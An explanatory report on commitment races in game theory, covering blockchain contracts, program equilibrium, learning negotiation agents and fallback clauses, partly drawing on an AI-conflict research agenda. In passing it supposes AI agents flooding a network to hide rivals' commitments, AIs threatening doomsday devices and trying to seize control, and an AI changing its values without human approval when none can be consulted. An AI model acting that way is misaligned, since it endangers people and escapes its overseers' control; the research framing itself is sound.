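Even if a ledger orders contracts perfectly, the order can decide who wins. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) study games in which players can deploy contracts before they play. They draw each game as a tree whose branches are the possible moves, and treat a contract as a cut that removes some branches belonging to the player who deploys it. In Chicken, for example, throwing out the steering wheel cuts off the Swerve branch. To find the outcome, they consider every possible cut and reason backward from the end of the game.

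If only one player can deploy a contract, that player is the Stackelberg leader in the duopoly. If two can, the first contract can depend on what the second contains, so the first player can threaten to punish the other for deploying the wrong contract. In Boomerang, by contrast, an early committer can't respond to a later commitment unless somebody invites it to. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach argue that being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract.

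In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, Ines has a coin worth 1 point, which she can keep or give to Jack. If she keeps it, Jack can set off a bomb that takes 100 points from each of them. Without contracts, Ines keeps the coin, because Jack would gain nothing by setting off the bomb.

| Who can deploy a contract | What the first contract does | Jack's payoff | Ines's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
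| Nobody | – | 0 | 1 |
| Jack, then Ines | Sets off the bomb unless Jack gets the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Ines, then Jack | Keeps the coin whatever Jack deploys | 0 | 1 |

If Jack deploys first, Ines can see that keeping the coin would set off the bomb, so she gives it up. If Ines deploys first, Jack can see that making his threat would only blow them both up, so he doesn't make it.

This reasoning assumes that the second player has read the first contract. If each sends a contract before seeing the other's, Jack commits to using the bomb and Ines commits to keeping the coin, so the bomb goes off whichever contract comes first in the block.

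### Games that contracts can't change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if giving the players contracts, in any order, does not change its equilibrium payoffs. In a resilient game, nobody has a reason to race to deploy. They prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players have contracts is also resilient when fewer do. The coin game is not resilient even when only one player can deploy a contract, because Jack's contract alone gets him the coin.

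It isn't always obvious whether a game is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach examine two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In the first, the seller of a digital file publishes its hash, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the system checks the file against the hash. A buyer who disputes a correct delivery loses the deposit, and a buyer who disputes a wrong one gets all the money back.

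Suppose the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and each deposit is $20. In an honest sale, the buyer gains $40. But if the seller deploys a contract first, the seller can threaten to send the wrong file unless the buyer deploys a contract that disputes even a correct delivery. A buyer who refuses breaks even. A buyer who obeys gets the file but loses the deposit, for a gain of $20, so obeying is the better choice. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack assumes a seller who will hurt the buyer if doing so costs the seller nothing.

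If the buyer deploys first, the sale goes ahead honestly. The same happens if only the seller can deploy a contract, because the threat works by making the buyer give up by contract the choice to accept the file. Being able to make a binding commitment therefore leaves the buyer worse off.

The second system is resilient. It settles disputes through an oracle that sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provokes a false dispute might lose it. The seller then has no reason to provoke one, and the threat has less force against the buyer. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that testing a system for resilience is computationally hard in general, though it is easy when there are two players who can see each other's moves.

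Contracts can also help their users. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* shows that they can support efficient outcomes that wouldn't be equilibria without them. In earlier work on block fees, Landis and Schwartzbach found that the first user to deploy a contract could get a transaction included for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gained at the expense of the miner who built the block. Alice and Bob might likewise use contracts to avoid a bidding war, but whoever deployed first would probably set the terms.

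### AI agents on a public ledger

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperation between AIs often assumes that commitments are reliable. Many methods assume a trusted mediator, or assume that each agent can verify the others' programs or training processes. A mediator might take bribes or misreport what an agent has committed to. Sun and colleagues suggest that AI agents could instead commit through systems like Ethereum, which use cryptography to reduce the need to trust a single party.

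These systems have weaknesses too, as the frontrunning of transactions shows. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete to be the Stackelberg leader. An agent might even deliberately delay the news by flooding the network so that the mediator doesn't see other agents' commitments.

An agent may also want to prove which program it is running without revealing the program. In 2023, cryptographic proofs could do this for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but they added 10 to 20 times the normal running time. Watching for cheating and punishing it afterwards takes less computation, but the penalty may not deter an agent that can gain far more by cheating.

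Sun and colleagues therefore call for tests of how well AI agents coordinate through these systems in a wide range of games. They see existing blockchains as useful for this because real money gives agents and attackers an incentive to look for weaknesses.

### Slow news and commitments made elsewhere

A ledger like Ethereum gives the parties a shared order, proof of what each has published, and automatic enforcement of what happens on the chain, but it doesn't give them instant news. In the model of the two drivers, committing was worth the risk only if the time between openings was at least 6.3 times the news delay. If Alice and Bob use contracts that ignore each other and count a new block as proof after 12 seconds, openings have to be at least 75 seconds apart. If they wait 13 minutes for finality, the minimum rises to about 82 minutes.

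Boomerang would need a longer tentative period for the same reason. If Bob wants to be certain of the order and then needs ten seconds to decide, the period has to last more than 13 minutes, but Alice and Bob are due to meet after three minutes. They could instead rely on a recent block and accept a small risk that the order will change.

The ledger also can't order commitments that it doesn't record. If Alice uses one blockchain and Bob uses another, each can prove what they did, but neither chain shows which commitment came first. Like Boomerang, a ledger can't stop Alice from committing physically, such as by throwing out a real steering wheel.

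## Conditional commitments and agreed fallbacks

Alice and Bob could also make their commitments less dangerous by making each driver's action depend on what the other has committed to. The simplest version is the rule "If I came second, I Swerve", from *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*. If both drivers add this exception to a commitment to Dare, and can agree on who committed first, exactly one of them Swerves. News of the other's commitment can arrive late, as long as it arrives before the cars meet.

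Outside such simple games, it is hard to know in advance which commitments need an exception. Suppose a carmaker commits to buying all the lithium from a certain mine for ten years. A week later, a battery firm that hasn't heard about the deal commits to building a factory that can run only on lithium from that mine. The battery firm would have needed unusual foresight to write an exception for the carmaker's deal. It could have promised to withdraw if any earlier commitment conflicted with its own, but the two firms might then disagree about what counts as a conflict, especially if the carmaker was willing to resell some of the lithium.

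The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AIs, discusses a different exception in a research agenda from April 2026. Suppose Garnet and Hazel can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and proof of this takes time to arrive. To avoid a clash, each could demand 60% unless it gets proof of an incompatible commitment. But if Hazel knows that such proof will make Garnet back down, Hazel has a reason to make a high demand, even a late one. Garnet can foresee this and may prefer to commit without the exception. The exception "if I came second" avoids this problem because a rival's late demand doesn't trigger it.

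### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extended conditional commitments to program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. In his example, two programmers decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public. Call them Carol and Dan, and suppose their payoffs are as follows, with Carol's first.

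| | Dan cooperates | Dan defects |
|---|---|---|
| Carol cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Carol defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without programs they both defect and get −2 each. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The programs match, so they cooperate, and Carol and Dan get −1 each. If Dan submits anything else, Carol's program defects and he gets −2 at best. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once.

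The same trick supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz's general program contains a plan for every player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can enforce, which in this game is −2. He proves that any combination of strategies that gives every player at least this much can be an equilibrium. Mutual defection is one of them. In another, Dan always cooperates while Carol cooperates half the time, so she averages −0.5 and he averages −2. Dan can't do better by submitting a different program, because the punishment would also hold him to −2.

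In Chicken, the lowest payoff that one driver can force on the other is −20. Programs can therefore make it an equilibrium for both to Swerve or for either driver to win, but they don't help the drivers choose among these outcomes.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) studied a more abstract version in which players choose commitment devices instead of programs and can also decline to commit. Conditional commitments can easily become circular. If Carol and Dan each promise to do whatever the other does, both promises hold whether they both cooperate or both defect. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains that the devices avoid this by responding to which device the other player chose, not to what that device ends up doing.

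According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, the result of Kalai and colleagues also covers correlated play, in which players coordinate their random choices. With a shared coin toss, Alice and Bob's devices could give them −5 each on average. If they have to randomize independently and both follow the same strategy, the most they can get is about −18.0 each, because they sometimes both Dare and often both Swerve.

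Tennenholtz's program also requires the other program to be an exact copy, so two programs that would behave identically may defect against each other because one has an extra line of code. Later researchers designed programs that simulate each other instead of comparing their text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't reach Tennenholtz's full range of outcomes unless they share a source of randomness.

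### Secrets that one side wants to keep

So far, each player has known what every outcome is worth to the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead let players have private information, and give them devices that reveal it only to a player whose own device meets certain conditions.

Their example is a dispute over territory. The numbers here are made up for this report. Northland offers Southland a share of land worth 100, and Southland can accept or go to war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes all the land. Southland wins with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it expects to get 60 from a war if strong and 20 if weak. Northland thinks there is only a 10% chance that the army is strong. If Northland offers 20, only a weak Southland accepts, and Northland gets 74 on average. If it offers 60, Southland always accepts, and Northland keeps 40. Northland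 therefore offers 20, and a strong Southland fights.

A strong Southland could prevent the war by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Northland could then attack by surprise. If the attack would lower its payoff by 30, Southland would prefer war even to a peace offer of 60. With conditional disclosure, Southland can admit the inspectors only if Northland's device rules out the surprise attack and offers 65 to a strong Southland. Southland then gets 65 instead of 60, and Northland gets 35 instead of the 20 it would expect from the war.

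DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least the payoff the others could force it down to. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If a player submits the wrong device, the others punish it and don't reveal their private information to it. An earlier result by Forges (2013) applied only to outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because players in their model can verify whatever the others reveal.

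### Agents that learn to make deals

These results show which agreements would be stable, but not whether anyone would find them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with software agents that learn by trial and error, each trying to maximise its own reward.

At every step, each agent proposes an action for itself. All the agents see the proposals and decide at the same time whether to accept the joint plan. The plan is binding if everyone accepts it; otherwise, they all choose freely. During training, an agent considers how its proposal affects the others' willingness to accept. In some versions, the training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal.

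In the prisoner's dilemma above, the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation, and to defect whenever there was no deal. Agents trained without any way to commit ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer to transfer rewards to each other. Agents with a mediator that tried to maximise everyone's total reward did second best.

The researchers also tried a game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a line. Each gains one point for every place it has moved forward but loses two for every place the other has moved. The new agents learned to stay back, while those in the comparison groups did not.

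In a third game, one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, so no deal about a single step benefits both. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the agents commit to several steps at once, and the agents learned to take turns, each gaining 1 over two steps. The method also worked in a game with up to ten agents who could contribute to a common pool. With the penalty on one-sided proposals, the agents accepted more than 99% of the joint plans.

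None of these games involves a race, because no agent can bind itself alone. Alice can't use this system to force Bob to Swerve. She can only propose it, and he can refuse. This makes the system safer than one that enforces any commitment an agent makes, but an agent that expects to win a race has a reason to commit outside it.

### What late news would break

In all these models, the players choose their programs, devices or acceptances simultaneously and verify them without delay. In Tennenholtz's game, a single computer has both programs before either acts. Carol's program could reach the computer an hour before Dan's without changing the result, as long as Dan couldn't read hers in the meantime. News of a conditional commitment therefore has to arrive before the parties act, but not necessarily before they commit. For Alice and Bob, this could mean that the news has three minutes to arrive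 instead of one second.

If the news arrives after even this later deadline, the programs need a rule for silence. Suppose Carol's program has to act before Dan's arrives. If it treats silence as a mismatch, it defects, and they lose the benefit of cooperating even if Dan submitted an exact copy. If it treats silence as a match, it cooperates, and Dan can exploit this by deliberately sending a defecting program late, which gets him 0 and leaves her with −3. In the system that Zhu and colleagues tested, a missing acceptance could count as a refusal. That would be safe, but good deals would then fail when messages were slow.

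News of a commitment can also arrive too early. If Bob can read Alice's program before he submits his own, she can win by submitting one that always Dares, so they are again racing to publish first. Simultaneous submission prevents this but forces each side to guess what the other will submit.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* how such guesses can go wrong. Carol and Dan each have an AI assistant, and the two assistants arrange a meeting between them. If Carol and Dan meet on Monday, Carol gets 3 and Dan gets 1. If they meet on Tuesday, Carol gets 1 and Dan gets 3. If they meet on Wednesday, each gets 1. If the assistants choose different days, there is no meeting and both get nothing.

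If Dan's assistant either insists on Tuesday or gives way only to a program that insists on Monday, Carol's assistant can always get her 1 by choosing Tuesday. Insisting on Monday gets her 3 if Dan's assistant gives way and nothing if it doesn't, so her assistant should insist if it thinks the chance that Dan's will give way is above one third. Dan's assistant may reason the same way, and if both insist, Carol and Dan never meet. Each assistant can read the other's program, but neither program contains anything that would help them avoid this.

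### Keep the demand but add a fallback

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original way of bargaining, whatever the original outcome would have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea for people who bargain through representatives. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over land could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the land as it would have had of winning the war. If the land is worth 100, their chances are even, and each would lose 10 by fighting, then each expects 50 from the lottery but only 40 from the war. Neither has to lower its demands or agree on what would be fair.

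DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs. Each player starts with a default program, which can make any demand, and wraps it in a renegotiation program. When two renegotiation programs meet, they first compute the outcome of their defaults. If it would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. A renegotiation program also follows its default against any other kind of program. Carol's assistant could still insist on Monday and Dan's on Tuesday, with a clause in each program that moves the meeting to Wednesday if the demands clash.

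Unlike "If I came second, I Swerve", this clause doesn't depend on who was first, and nobody has to list the conflicting commitments in advance, because the programs check for a conflict when they meet. The fallback doesn't have to be a friendly settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs bargaining over the values of their successor, where one AI has threatened to set off a doomsday device. Their fallback might be for both to try to seize control without using such a device.

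The parties may still disagree about which fallback to use. Dan might want Tuesday, or Carol might prefer a coin toss between Monday and Tuesday. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several fallbacks it would accept. If the lists overlap, an agreed rule picks one of the best options they have in common.

### 100 units and two demands

Suppose Garnet and Hazel have 100 units of computing power to divide. Garnet can use at most 60 and Hazel at most 70, and each demands everything it can use. If they fight, they get nothing.

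| | Garnet gets | Hazel gets | Units wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel gives in | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Garnet gives in | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| They clash without a fallback | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| They clash with the minimum fallback | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Garnet lists every fallback that gives Hazel exactly 40 and itself at least 30, and Hazel lists every fallback that gives Garnet exactly 30 and itself at least 40. The only fallback on both lists gives Garnet 30 and Hazel 40, which is what each would have got by giving in.

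Garnet can still hope for more, so its list includes its favourite outcome, 60 for itself and 40 for Hazel, in case Hazel accepts it. Garnet can also make its list depend on Hazel's, because always including the minimum fallback might displace a fallback that suited Garnet better, such as 40 for Garnet and 35 for Hazel.

But Garnet has a reason not to offer Hazel more than 40. If the fallback gave Hazel 50, Hazel would do better by clashing than by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the parties may therefore fail to improve on the minimum, so the last 30 units can go to waste.

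The guarantee in their main theorem is each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. Here, efficient divisions range from 60 for Garnet and 40 for Hazel to 30 for Garnet and 70 for Hazel, so the guarantee is 30 for Garnet and 40 for Hazel. If each could use all 100 units, giving everything to either one would also be efficient, and the guarantee would be zero for both, even if they demanded only 60 and 70. That would be no better than a fight that left them with nothing, but better than one that did further damage. The Center's agenda describes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. This is accurate when both demand the most they could possibly get, as Garnet and Hazel do here.

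### What each side has to believe

A fallback makes a clash less harmful, which could encourage higher demands. Suppose Hazel isn't sure whether Garnet will insist on 60. Without a fallback, a demand for 70 gets Hazel 70 if Garnet gives in and nothing otherwise, so accepting 40 is better unless the chance that Garnet gives in is above 57%. With the fallback, Hazel gets at least 40 either way, so demanding 70 is better if there is any chance it will work. Garnet may then end up with 30 instead of 60.

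DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming each player is certain that adding the minimum fallbacks won't make the other's program respond more harshly, and that the other program will at most add some of these fallbacks to its own list. Under this assumption, adding the minimum fallbacks never lowers a player's expected payoff. The theorem also requires that players add them when indifferent.

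The agenda gives an argument for the assumption. Garnet can make the fallback conditional on Hazel's program not bargaining harder against programs that offer one. Bargaining harder would then defeat its own purpose, because Hazel would lose the fallback. But Garnet has to verify both what Hazel has committed to and what Hazel's program would have done if Garnet's had offered no fallback, a situation that never happens.

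The Center worries that an agent might ignore the details of the other's program and react only to whether it offers fallbacks at all. The agent could then refuse to take part and bargain harder against anyone who does. The Center also notes that the published program offers its fallback to any program of the same general type, so a rival has little to lose by being more aggressive. It thinks a conditional offer would fix this, but hasn't confirmed that the mathematics works.

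It is also unclear what it means to keep one's demands the same. Hazel might demand 60% whether or not Garnet's program has a fallback clause, and so appear not to be exploiting the clause. But Hazel might have chosen 60% because it expected most rivals to have one, and would have demanded only 50% if it had known Garnet's program didn't. The Center isn't sure whether Garnet should object to this.

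### Adopting the clause in time

A fallback can work even if news of a commitment arrives late. Suppose a computer steers each car, and a driver commits by locking it into Dare with one exception: both cars Swerve if the computers find that both drivers have locked in Dare with this same exception. When both drivers commit this way, each loses 20 instead of 100. If a driver who hears in time that the other has committed still gives way, the average payoff at λd = 0.1 rises from −14.0 to −6.4. The computers need proof of both commitments before the cars meet, but the drivers don't need it before they commit.

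With this fallback, however, Bob has no reason to give way when he hears of Alice's commitment in time. He gets −20 whether he Swerves or commits and triggers the fallback, which would cut Alice's payoff from 10 to −20. He could therefore punish her without losing anything, unlike the students in the laboratory, who gave up some of their own earnings to punish leading firms. The drivers could restore his reason to give way by making the fallback slightly worse than Swerving, for instance with a one-point fine for each driver. But at λd = 0.2, they would still commit at every opening, which they wouldn't do if a clash meant death.

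The theorem also assumes that players choose their programs independently. If Alice can announce hers first, she may hope to influence Bob's choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that a first mover who includes a fallback could also reveal private information, such as a fear of conflict. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous choices, but the Center wants to check this more carefully. If fallbacks are harder to arrange once one side has moved, waiting too long could rule them out.

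The order of an agent's own commitments may matter even more for another safe Pareto improvement, called a surrogate goal. Suppose Garnet's developers make it care about a worthless object slightly more than about the thing it needs to protect. A rival that wants to threaten Garnet now has a reason to threaten the object instead, and carrying out that threat would destroy nothing of value.

For this to work, Garnet should probably adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. It will then care about the object when it decides how much to demand, so it will be as careful as if the threat were to something valuable. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that any later threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, it has less reason to keep them moderate. An agent that hurries to commit is more likely to fix its demands before adopting the surrogate goal.

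Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. In an example from the agenda, they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt one when it is impossible to consult a human. The Center also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safer ways to bargain. It says the models it has used so far are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

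A fallback clause added later has no effect if the other side has already committed without one. If Hazel locked in a demand in 2030, a fallback clause that Garnet adds to its own program in 2035 will work only if Hazel's program has one too.
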